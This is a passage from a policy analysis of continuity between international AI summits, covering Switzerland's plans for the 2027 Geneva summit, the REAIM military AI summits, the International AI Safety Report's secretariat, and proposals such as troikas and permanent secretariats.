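The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its Delegate on 12 August to lead the work. She directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025 and was the first person to serve two full terms in that post. She will help position the summit, recruit prominent participants and encourage initiatives that might come out of it. *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published in the Swiss trade magazine ICTjournal, describes her role as overall direction, while the government's English release calls it "overall coordination".

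Switzerland appointed Gianotti ten months before the Geneva summit, and France appointed Bouverot eleven months before Paris. Gianotti has a stronger record than Bouverot of running a large body whose member governments have to agree. Her appointment is weaker evidence of continuity with New Delhi, since CERN had no part in the summit series.

Outside groups have been able to comment from an early stage. On 1 April, Schneider and Reubi helped moderate an invitation-only roundtable in Zürich. The organisers collected 55 written submissions and sent a report to the government twelve days after the roundtable. On 6 May, OFCOM co-hosted the online workshop with the Global Network Initiative and an Indian research centre, the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. More than 65 people took part. The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, the annual conference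 that the ITU holds with Switzerland as co-host.

Like every earlier host, Switzerland has its own interests. The government expects the event to strengthen the country's position in digital policy and as a centre for research. digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* invites members of the Swiss industry association to show their innovations at a side event.

International law and fundamental rights have become less prominent in Switzerland's summit plans since the bid. The government said in June 2025 and again in February 2026 that the summit would highlight them. BOOM quoted Parmelin in New Delhi urging smaller countries to "organise" so that a few great powers did not control AI's future. Neither international law nor fundamental rights appears in the August release or on OFCOM's page. Swiss officials raised rights again with ThePrint in June, so they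 have not dropped the subject, but it is no longer one of the summit's headline aims. Participants at the May workshop had put human rights first in every regional group.

### Four versions of continuity

The Swiss have spoken about continuity more often than any host since South Korea and the United Kingdom, but they have meant different things by it. In May, according to the Global Network Initiative, OFCOM was considering how to "institutionalise the summit series". It wanted to carry the series' outcomes forward without duplicating the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance or AI for Good. This was the most ambitious version of continuity, since an institution could keep records and ask governments what they had done.

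By July the aim had become "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reported that Rösti presented this aim at AI for Good and said Geneva would build on the momentum of New Delhi and on the discussions begun at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reported that officials called these processes a key priority. Such a process could be an office with staff, or just an agreed calendar and a rule for choosing hosts.

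In its August release, the Federal Council said it aims to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" with an impact that lasts beyond the summit, but it named no institution or process. Paris and New Delhi both produced initiatives intended to last, and India, the next host after Paris, took up none of the Paris ones. In October, Parmelin promised Modi continuity "between the two summits and beyond" but did not say what would continue.

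Officials may still be working on the more ambitious version, and ministers may have left it out of the release because other governments had not agreed to it. A host that wants a standing process has to persuade countries that have avoided creating one since 2023. The United States is the hardest to persuade, after Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright in New Delhi. The published record also fits a less generous explanation, that the idea was scaled back as it moved from specialist officials to the cabinet.

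### New Delhi's work in the Geneva plans

The August release and OFCOM's page do not name any of the products that governments noted in the New Delhi Declaration. Neither mentions the charter on access to AI resources, the store of tools for trusted AI or the network of scientific institutions. The companies' promises on usage data and on how well AI works in different languages are also missing. The declaration's subjects are better represented, as the table shows.

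| Subject in the New Delhi Declaration | Where it appears in preparations for Geneva |
|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Computing access, discussed in Bengaluru |
| Economic growth and social good | First Swiss priority, "prosperity and progress for all" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Second Swiss priority, "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" |
| Science | AI for research, discussed in Bengaluru |
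| Access for social empowerment | Nothing specific |
| Human capital | Early Swiss signals about exchanges with African universities |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy use of data centres, discussed in Bengaluru |

Parmelin gave one concrete example of building on India's work, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which promotes AI research and the sharing of its benefits across all regions. ICAIN's purpose is close to that of India's charter, but the network did not come out of the New Delhi summit. Switzerland would therefore be pursuing an Indian theme through a different body, much as India had done with a French theme.

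The themes will probably carry over to Geneva, but only because they are so broad that almost any AI programme could claim to serve prosperity and trust. The return of two subjects from earlier summits is more informative. The second Swiss priority includes the word "safe", after India had kept safety out of the New Delhi Declaration, and OFCOM describes Geneva as a summit on AI governance, the Paris theme that India left out. This suggests that a host can recover older subjects without any shared host, since Switzerland had sent Rösti to Bletchley and Paris and could read the texts.

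The test of dated commitments can hardly be applied yet, because governments set no clear deadlines in New Delhi and Switzerland has no missed ones to ask about. Participants from Asia at the May workshop asked whether Geneva would track and carry forward progress on earlier commitments, but the published account includes no Swiss answer. Several groups there wanted a public register of promises, with owners and timelines. The older promises on severe risk also remain open, since no host has published an assessment of the companies' frameworks. Switzerland could publish one under its second priority but has not said it will.

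### Signs to look for in June 2027

Warm words about New Delhi will be common at Geneva and will prove little. More useful signs would be:

- **The final text names New Delhi's products.** Citing the declaration alone would cost nothing, though it would still be more than India did for its predecessors. Endorsing the charter or the store of tools, or giving either a budget, would be real evidence of follow-up.
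- **Companies report on their New Delhi promises.** They could publish data on how people use their models, or test results in languages other than English. An open session would be much better than the private reports at Seoul, because outsiders could compare the answers with the promises.
- **India has a post.** An Indian official might chair a session or present what has become of the seven products. If India attends only as a guest, its influence will have ended with its own summit.
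- **The Swiss publish an account of what governments have done since February 2026.** Even a short one, with countries reporting on themselves, would be the first of its kind in the series.
- **The UAE appears as co-chair in the Swiss programme, with named staff.** This would matter more for the 2028 summit than for New Delhi's legacy. The Emirati government would then know at first hand what Geneva had left to do.
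- **Governments agree on a standing process with someone responsible for it.** If they also set a date by which the UAE has to report on the results, the next handover will be easier to judge than this one.

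## The summits on military AI: a series with several co-hosts

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a separate series covering AI in weapons, intelligence, command and logistics, have kept a former host on at every handover. The general AI summits have done so only once, when the United Kingdom co-hosted Seoul. The REAIM summits began in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, and, like the general summits, have no secretariat. The Netherlands and South Korea have helped run all three REAIM summits.

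| Summit | Host | Co-hosts or partners | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 15–16 February 2023 | Netherlands | South Korea | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 9–10 September 2024 | South Korea | Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, United Kingdom | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 4–5 February 2026 | Spain | Netherlands, South Korea | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No |

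### Who joined the organisers, and who left

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), both countries had encouraged others to contribute, which helped bring in participants from all over the world. In The Hague, Park Jin, then the Korean foreign minister, announced that his country would host the second summit "in cooperation with the Netherlands" (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM 2023*). The handover to Seoul therefore combined both kinds of overlap, because the incoming host was involved early and the outgoing host stayed on. No handover between the general AI summits has yet done both.

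South Korea at first planned to co-host the second summit with the Netherlands and Singapore, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Kenya and the United Kingdom had joined them by the opening, as the ministry describes in *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session*. The aim was to keep any single nation from dominating the discussions, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military*.

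Spain did not co-host the Seoul summit, where officials were still discussing where and when the next one would take place. By May 2025 the Spanish government was preparing the third summit "in coordination with" the Dutch and Korean governments, which stayed on as former hosts, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain will host an international summit* (2025). The additional co-hosts at Seoul, Singapore, Kenya and Britain, did not stay on as organisers, and the announcement does not mention them. Kenya kept a smaller role by hosting the African consultations before both the second and third summits, as UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, noted.

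There is one official clue to what the Dutch and Koreans did for A Coruña, an agreement between Spain's foreign ministry and the city published in the official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica*, 2026). Under the agreement, the ministry was to coordinate the summit's content with "associated countries" (*países asociados*). The clauses on invitations, the programme and the regional consultations mention no foreign partner. This suggests that the former hosts helped with the content while Spain kept control of the guest list and the programme. But the agreement mainly settles practical matters, including up to €2 million for a conference centre and an official meal, so its drafters had little reason to describe the partners' role in full.

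### The work between summits

South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations before the Seoul summit, between February and June 2024, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and online. Spain joined them to hold five more before the A Coruña summit, between May and December 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. In most places a local government co-hosted.

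Yasmin Afina, a researcher at UNIDIR, attended all ten meetings and wrote the report on each round. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) describes how four of the first five meetings began with a day of forecasting exercises, after which states compared their policies and priorities. The next year, the organisers followed participants' recommendation and added a tabletop exercise in which people worked through a fictional crisis, from buying an AI system to investigating what went wrong.

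The Dutch government launched an expert commission, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, at The Hague and gave it two years to make recommendations. The commission released its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, and its members took part in the A Coruña summit, according to *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026), a page from HCSS, the Dutch think tank that published the report. Governments at the summit took note of the report and invited everyone to develop a "responsible by design" approach. The commission that the first host created thus supplied a main idea for the third summit's text, three years after the Netherlands had given up the chair.

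### What the three texts kept, added and dropped

The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) is a cautious document of 25 points. Governments and other participants acknowledged that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will lead to. They warned that adopting it too late could leave a country at a disadvantage and adopting it too early could cause harm. The Blueprint for Action from REAIM (2024) turns these concerns into principles, and the Pathways to Action from REAIM (2026) turns many of the principles into recommended procedures.

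| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" | States and individuals answer for omissions as well as actions |
| Human role | "Human oversight" of AI systems | "Human judgement and control over the use of force" | AI should support human judgement, not replace it |
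| Nuclear weapons | Absent | Human control over decisions on their use | Absent |
| Spread of weapons of mass destruction | Absent | Prevent AI from contributing to it | Absent |
| Testing | Warning against adoption without enough of it | Further discussion of protocols | Part of doctrine and procurement, with certification where appropriate |
| Steps at home | National strategies and principles | National strategies, legal reviews | Also risk assessments, audit trails, incident reports, a responsible official |
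| Steps between states | Exchange of good practice | Confidence-building measures, not specified | Sharing policies, visits, crisis communication |
| Future AI | Risks that nobody can yet foresee | "Unforeseeable" risks | Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, by name |

Most of this is steady development, and each new text names the ones before it. The list of national measures in the Pathways is also much more practical than anything in the declarations of the general AI summits. It covers training before operational use, reviews after an operation, and records that would let an investigator trace a decision. The measures are all voluntary, and the Pathways softens many of them with phrases such as "where appropriate".

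The most conspicuous loss is the clause on nuclear weapons, which the Seoul summit had added. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) reports that several Latin American and Caribbean states objected to it. Their region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and they feared that such language could legitimise the weapons. Participants from other regions wanted REAIM to do more on the subject. Neither Spain nor its partners have explained the omission, so the objections are only a likely reason. If the omission was meant to win over the region, it mostly failed, since only Chile, Ecuador and Panama are listed as endorsers.

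Governments also dropped the phrase about human control over the use of force, though they kept the reference to human responsibility. Spain's own Ministry of Foreign Affairs had stressed "preserving human responsibility and control at all times", especially when force is used, in its account of the summit's close, *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026). The Netherlands and South Korea had both helped run the summit that adopted the earlier wording, and both endorsed the new text. As continuing partners, they had a chance to defend the phrase, but it is unknown whether they tried.

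### Fewer signatures

At the close of the first summit, Hoekstra put the number of endorsing countries at more than 60 (*Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gave the count a month later as 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. That would include both China and the United States. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, excludes China from the endorsers of both early texts. The Geneva account is probably right, because it is more specific and much closer to the event.

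At Seoul, 61 states supported the Blueprint, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but China did not. India and Israel attended without signing, and the organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reported.

Only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, and the United States joined China in not signing. By July 2026, the list of signatories in the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* had grown to 45 states, about two thirds of them European. It includes all six governments that have hosted or co-hosted a summit, and every government that co-hosted a regional consultation except Costa Rica. Co-hosting may have made governments more willing to sign, but those that volunteered were probably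 sympathetic already.

Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Afina, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government wants restraint but fears restricting itself while its adversaries move ahead.

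States had already given other reasons at the 2025 consultations. Some had seen the Blueprint only when they arrived in Seoul, too late to get approval at home. Others did not want to endorse anything before they had a national policy. Some participants saw the initiative as Western-led, although South Korea, Singapore and Kenya had been among the hosts. Many preferred to negotiate at the United Nations, where the General Assembly has passed two resolutions on military AI. The Assembly's process was due to hold its first informal meeting in Geneva in June 2026, according to GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026).

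Afina found that many states that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept attending the consultations. Still, the texts of this series became more concrete as fewer states signed them, the opposite of what happened in New Delhi.

### How REAIM does on the four tests

The themes of international law, human responsibility, training and help for countries with less expertise carried through all three texts. Spain promised in advance to build on its predecessors' documents, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* gives the summit's purpose as turning principles "previously agreed" into practical measures.

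None of the texts sets a deadline for a government or company, so there are almost no dated commitments to check. The only time limit was the commission's two years. Its report appeared about two and a half years after the Dutch government announced the commission, but it may still have been on time if the members started work some months after the announcement.

REAIM has gone further than the general AI summits in reviewing what earlier meetings achieved. In 2025 the organisers asked states why they had or had not endorsed the two earlier texts, and what difference REAIM had made at home. African participants reported steady progress on national strategies, many of which dated from 2024 and 2025. Others said that REAIM had informed their legal reviews of new weapons. These are participants' own accounts, Afina rarely says which state made which claim, and South Korea and Spain paid for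 the study. REAIM may not have caused the African strategies, since governments everywhere were writing AI strategies in those years. But the organisers let an outside institute publish the complaints along with the praise, and no host of a general AI summit has published anything comparable.

Staff continuity is strong for summits without a secretariat. The Dutch and Korean ministries had a role each time, and Afina followed the process through two rounds of consultations. Political upheaval did less damage to REAIM than to the Seoul commitments on frontier AI. South Korea still hosted the Asia-Pacific consultation in May 2025, five months after President Yoon's impeachment. REAIM may have been more resilient partly because foreign and defence ministries run it, whereas the general AI summits depend more on a president or prime minister.

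Although two governments had been involved in REAIM from the start, states complained in 2025 that it had no mechanism for institutional memory and that they did not know whom to contact about past summits or the consultations. For many of them, this was an obstacle to endorsing REAIM's texts. Participants recommended a strategy for REAIM and a single international contact point. The Pathways text instead recommends contact points within each government, and it contains no strategy for the series.

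To use the co-hosts more fully, RSIS (2025), a Singapore research school, had proposed working groups on particular issues, with each of the five Seoul co-hosts leading one. Three of the five did not co-host the next summit, so the groups would have needed a rule for keeping their leaders.

### Co-hosts or a narrower subject?

The content of the REAIM summits has changed less than that of the general AI summits. The former hosts probably deserve some of the credit, because they kept the consultations going under a new host and the Dutch commission gave that host material to work with. Spain, which had not co-hosted before, could easily have started afresh, as France did in Paris.

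The subject also keeps the agenda stable. The law of armed conflict applies whoever hosts, and the same foreign and defence ministries send delegates. Korean officials acknowledged at Seoul that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as principles published elsewhere, including a 2023 American declaration on military AI, so its content did not depend on the co-hosts alone. Hosts have also used these summits to promote their industries. The Dutch had a hub where companies showed their products, and Korean firms exhibited in the lobby of the Seoul hotel, but these displays took place alongside the talks and did not become the theme of either summit.

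South Korea offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it hosted both kinds of summit in 2024, four months apart, with Britain as a co-host each time. In May it widened the agenda beyond safety to innovation and inclusivity. In September it kept to the subject of the Hague summit and developed that summit's principles into a longer list. Since the hosts were partly the same, the subject seems to explain much of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because South Korea had co-hosted the Hague summit, and so had a stake in its Call to Action, but had only been a guest at Bletchley.

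A REAIM summit without the Netherlands or South Korea among its organisers would help to separate the two explanations, but there has not been one yet. In the Pathways text, governments called on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to work more closely with industry but did not name any.

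## The International AI Safety Report: continuity through a standing staff

The International AI Safety Report has continued through all three handovers between the general AI summits so far, including the one from Seoul to Paris, which had no shared host. It surveys published research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers might manage those risks. Unlike the summits, it has a standing staff, which the British government set up after Bletchley and still mostly houses.

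### Who runs the report

On the second day at Bletchley, the countries present agreed to support a report on the "state of the science" of frontier AI. According to the chair's statement that day, the UK government's *"State of the Science" Report* (2023), Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work and would "stand up the Secretariat" to support him and a panel of country representatives. They would summarise existing research, without making policy recommendations, before the next summit. The report was the only thing the participants agreed at Bletchley that had a chair, a secretariat and a deadline from the start.

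Bengio has more control over the report than a host has over a summit declaration. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he decides the scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. Each country at Bletchley could nominate one member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each edition and comments on drafts. If the members cannot agree, Bengio decides, and those who object can have their objections noted in a footnote or an appendix. A government therefore cannot weaken a sentence by threatening not to sign, the way it can with a summit declaration.

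The panel stays much the same whoever hosts. The rules called for a membership review after each summit, but in July 2025, two summits later, the members listed on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page were still the 30 countries invited to Bletchley, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD. South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all had seats, so every later host could comment on drafts whether or not it was running a summit. The nominees have varied backgrounds. India chose a computer scientist from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, China a professor at its Academy of Sciences, France its national coordinator for AI, and the United States a government lawyer.

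The secretariat recruits the writers, convenes the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the edits. It began in Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and has a second group of staff at Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Montreal. An update from November 2025, also titled *International AI Safety Report* (2025), names eight people in the British institute and five at Mila. The next full edition, three months later, lists all thirteen and one more in Britain. That is a short interval, but the Paris summit retained almost none of the people who had organised the Seoul summit. The secretariat's email address still contains "State of Science", a title the organisers dropped in February 2024.

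Britain pays for at least part of the report. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) credits the support of the British science and technology ministry, and the British Crown owns the copyright. Neither government nor Mila appears to have published a budget, and it is unclear who pays the staff in Montreal.

### Three editions and their hosts

| Edition | Published | Next summit | Countries on the panel | In the governments' summit texts |
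|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim | May 2024 | Seoul, 21 May | 30 | Yes |
| First full | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10 February | 30 | No |
| Second | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, 16 February | 29 | No |

The interim edition had the warmest reception. The British institute, UK AISI, released it the week before the Seoul summit and described it as inspired by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. Ministers at Seoul acknowledged its publication and promised to work together on later reports. According to Digital Policy Alert, the leaders' Statement of Intent on safety science also backed shared reports of this kind. This support is unsurprising, since Britain both sponsored the report and co-hosted the summit.

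The French gave the report less prominence in Paris. Bengio presented the first full edition on Thursday 6 February, when scientists opened the week of events, according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). He presented it again on the second day of the main summit, at a side conference that the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) ran with Microsoft and others.

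The statement that governments adopted does not mention the report. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes a promise to start a different body, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. France therefore favoured a body that had not yet been set up over the report's panel, where it already had a nominee. The French may have preferred the UN because every country belongs to it. They had complained that most existing AI forums were too narrow, and the same complaint could be made of the report's panel, which had 30 countries.

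Wildeford (2025), in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, accused the organisers of pushing the report into a side event and ignoring it completely. The report was presented on the Thursday, so "completely" is too strong, but the criticism is fair of the statement. AI for Good, the ITU's conference programme, more mildly called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". The contrast is odd because the report proposes no rules. Its subject, the dangers of advanced AI, probably suited the mood in Paris less well than its method did.

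On a panel with Bengio in Paris, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University, jokingly thanked him for the "very, very long" report, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. She said that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and that she had not finished it. She also teased the British about the name "AI Safety Institute", saying that China had chosen a name with "development" and "network" in it to emphasise collaboration.

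Her remark is weak evidence of China's official position. The panel was a side event run by the Tony Blair Institute, and she told the audience that China was willing to work with others on AI safety, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). China also kept its seat on the report's panel. But she was right to raise the length, since a document for policymakers is of little use if they don't finish it. The first edition had 298 pages and the second has 220, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

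India gave the second edition a warmer welcome, at least before the summit. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister whose department was organising the New Delhi meeting, wrote one of its forewords. He singled out dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take a particular step if a model reaches a particular level of ability. In another foreword, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the report would be "showcased" in New Delhi. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) mentions neither the report nor the two measures that Vaishnaw had praised. The Indian government was evidently happier to recommend such ideas in a foreword than to put them into a text that it wanted the United States, Russia and China to endorse. Bengio told Transformer before the summit that he did not expect treaties but thought such events helped countries to coordinate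 informally.

Neither the Swiss government nor Bengio's team appears to have announced a third edition or a session on the report for the Geneva summit. The British government expects more editions, and wrote on its page for the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that future reports will appear on the report's own website. Both full editions came out less than two weeks before a summit, but Geneva is sixteen months after New Delhi, so the team will have to choose between publishing yearly and publishing for the summit. The team has already published outside the summit calendar, releasing two short updates in October and November 2025 because it thought AI was changing too fast for one report a year.

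The summits have widened their agendas since Bletchley, while the report has narrowed its scope. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, partly to complement the UN's new panel. This brings the report closer to Bletchley's original concerns than any summit has been since. It also contains a little of the follow-up that hosts have neglected. It counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which bears directly on the Seoul commitments, although the count does not measure the frameworks' quality.

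### The network of AI safety institutes

The network that leaders had announced at Seoul also began work between summits. Its members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists them as the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described themselves as technical organisations building on the Seoul statement. Less than three months later, the French government left the network out of the Paris statement, although a French office was a member. The United States chaired the network at the time.

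The institutes kept meeting, and by February 2026 they had renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. On 12 February UK AISI published an account of a recent meeting on how to evaluate AI models, which also looked ahead to New Delhi. The Indian declaration did not mention the network under either name. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made the network easier for some governments to support, and the British institute's own change of name may have had the same effect. The network has little need of a summit because its members have their own staff and budgets, though these vary in size. Wildeford noted that the institutes in France and India were mainly joint programmes of existing organisations, with no new resources.

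### Does having a staff explain it?

The report and the network suggest that work with its own staff and money continues regardless of who hosts the summits. Current AI, the foundation that India left out of its declaration, is equipped to continue in the same way. By contrast, no office was responsible for the proposals on risk thresholds, and ministers never published them. The companies' safety frameworks fall in between, since each company had staff who could write one but nobody had the job of judging the results.

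The report has also survived two political shocks that might have ended it. Britain's Conservative government commissioned it, and the Labour government that followed kept the secretariat running. The United States then seems to have left the panel. It had a nominee on the July 2025 list, but the second edition names 29 countries, and only the United States is missing. Bengio's website also gives the number of nominating countries as 29; the first edition had 30. Nobody appears to have explained the change. The staff still published on schedule, without the country where most leading AI developers are based.

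Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reached a similar conclusion after Paris. In his RUSI commentary he advised against trying to steer the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals, and argued that work on severe risks needed its own channels and the close involvement of technical experts. He was thinking more of the institutes than of the report, but both are channels of this kind.

This explanation has two problems. Governments tend to pay for staff when they already care about something, so the secretariat may be a sign of Britain's commitment as much as the reason the report has lasted. The report may also have lasted because it requires very little of governments. They don't have to sign it, change a policy or account for their own conduct, whereas agreeing on thresholds would have forced them to decide which risks were intolerable. The network is a better test of whether more demanding work can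 last, because its members have to run tests and share methods. It has lasted too, but it is only about two years old.

### Is British support a form of hosting?

One could object that the report doesn't show continuity without a shared host, because Britain never really stopped hosting it. Britain chose the chair, houses most of the staff, owns the copyright and supplies a minister for the foreword. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report still described the report as commissioned by the UK government when it announced the second edition. On this view, Britain is an outgoing host that has long been kept on for one piece of work instead of a whole summit.

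Calling Britain a host fairly describes the report's finances but stretches the word. Britain did not choose the guests, set the agenda or draft the final text in Paris or New Delhi. It did not sign the Paris statement, and the report still came out on time. The rules also limit Britain's authority over the report by leaving the content to Bengio, whereas a summit co-host has a say in the summit's text.

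The objection is stronger on how governments treated the report. They referred to it in their texts at Seoul, which Britain co-hosted, but not in Paris or New Delhi, where Britain was a guest. The staff could keep the report going and put it in front of delegates, but they could not get it into an agreed text. This comparison includes only one summit that Britain co-hosted, and by the time of Paris a new American administration was also hostile to talk of safety. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a formal role matters most while governments are drafting.

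The UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the report's secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". Three years after Bletchley, no government has announced one. The UN's scientific panel might be a natural candidate, since Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its members also said that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act on it, a point central to the International AI Safety Report.

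But the UN panel covers seven broad fields, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so a merged report would probably have less room for frontier risks. Bengio's team has so far treated the report and the panel as complementary. Until governments agree on another institution to run the report, a UK government spending decision could remove most of its staff, whoever hosts the next summit.

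## Proposals to strengthen or replace the shared host

Researchers and civil society groups have proposed several ways to carry work from one summit to the next without relying on a shared host. Velasco and colleagues published the fullest set in the Oxford memo in January 2025, a few weeks before the Paris summit. Its thirty authors came from universities, think tanks and Google DeepMind, in countries including Britain, Canada and China. They noted that signing it did not mean agreeing with every recommendation.

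Two of the authors had relevant experience. Henry de Zoete had helped run the Seoul summit, the memo's only example of joint hosting, as Britain's co-lead negotiator. Duncan Snidal had studied, with Vabulas, why governments so often cooperate without a secretariat. That may be one reason the memo stops well short of proposing a new international organisation.

### Joint hosting and its alternatives

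In joint hosting, two or more countries, perhaps a richer and a poorer one, share the work. Velasco and colleagues say this spreads costs, brings different perspectives together and provides "built-in continuity". They also warn that co-hosts have to coordinate more and could deadlock if they disagree on a key issue.

Continuity is less automatic than they suggest, because it depends on who the partner is. Britain could carry work from Bletchley to Seoul because it had hosted Bletchley. Singapore helped to host the second summit on military AI, in 2024, but did not help to organise the first or the third, so its role did not connect the second summit to either.

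A troika avoids this problem by choosing the partners automatically. The previous, current and next hosts work together, and at each handover the earliest host leaves and a newly chosen one joins. So each country serves through three summits, first learning, then leading, then advising. This combines the two kinds of overlap that the AI summits have tried separately. The G20 uses a troika, and Velasco and colleagues think the model passes on knowledge without a permanent institution. But they class it as light coordination, with the weaknesses they see in the present system, such as irregular records, and they expect it to work less well as membership grows. They also suggest that a troika could choose the guests.

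Three successive hosts can also agree on one programme for all their summits. The model is the Council of the EU, which national governments take turns chairing for six months, with each group of three preparing a joint eighteen-month programme. Each host keeps its own priorities within the joint programme.

Velasco and colleagues use the word "troika" for this too, but Vieira and Kajnč Lange (2012), in *Beyond continuity*, explain that the two arrangements differ. When Germany chaired the Council in 2007, its troika was Germany, its predecessor Finland and its successor Portugal. The trio, which shared a programme, was Germany, Portugal and Slovenia. A troika changes one member at every handover, whereas a trio starts and finishes together. A trio's programme therefore covers the two handovers inside the group but not the one to the next group. At the AI summits' present pace, a programme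 for three hosts would also have to last two years or more, which is a long time to plan ahead in this field.

A steering committee would take more control of the agenda away from the host. A standing group of governments, possibly with outside experts, would set priorities for several summits, and each host would choose which of them to emphasize. The Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that the OECD now hosts, has worked this way. Velasco and colleagues warn that such a committee can split politically or fall under the influence of one interest, and that it achieves little if its members from outside government are only there for show.

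The most modest secretariat they consider is a small permanent team that would stay on for several summits, keeping records and running operations. Each host would appoint its own staff to work alongside the team and would keep control of the agenda and invitations. The team could grow if the summit series did. Their example is the OECD's work for the G20, though they call it controversial. They also describe a fully independent secretariat, which could track promises between summits and would provide the strongest continuity. Governments would have to negotiate its terms and pay for it, and where it was housed could reduce trust in it, since China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD.

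### What Velasco and colleagues recommended

They recommended that regions take turns to host, with countries in the region bidding for the role. A core group of leading AI countries would choose between the bids two years ahead. Competition should produce hosts with enough money and commitment, and early notice would give them time to prepare. A small permanent team would support each host. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, guided by a multi-year programme that a committee of the core group would keep up to date.

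The core group would also have its own track at each summit, "Track 1", on governing the most capable AI systems. The host would run "Track 2", on wider public benefits, and invite a broader set of countries. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to discuss new research and check progress on earlier promises. In the two hosting periods after Seoul, they would have checked progress on the companies' safety frameworks and the governments' proposals on severe-risk thresholds.

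Joint hosting did not make the final list, despite its built-in continuity. The memo gives no reason, but a troika offers much of the same overlap with less risk of deadlock because one government stays in charge.

Only members of the proposed core group could bid to host, and the sixteen that Velasco and colleagues suggested did not include Switzerland, an omission that has since become awkward. They also wanted "neutral venues" so that the major AI powers would attend, and Switzerland fits that description better than most of the countries on their list. Choosing hosts by AI capability can give quite different results from choosing them by neutrality.

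The mixture also leaves authority unsettled, because the committee would set the agenda on advanced AI but hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". The committee could schedule a review of old promises, and the host could still decide not to publish the result.

### The case for leaving hosts free

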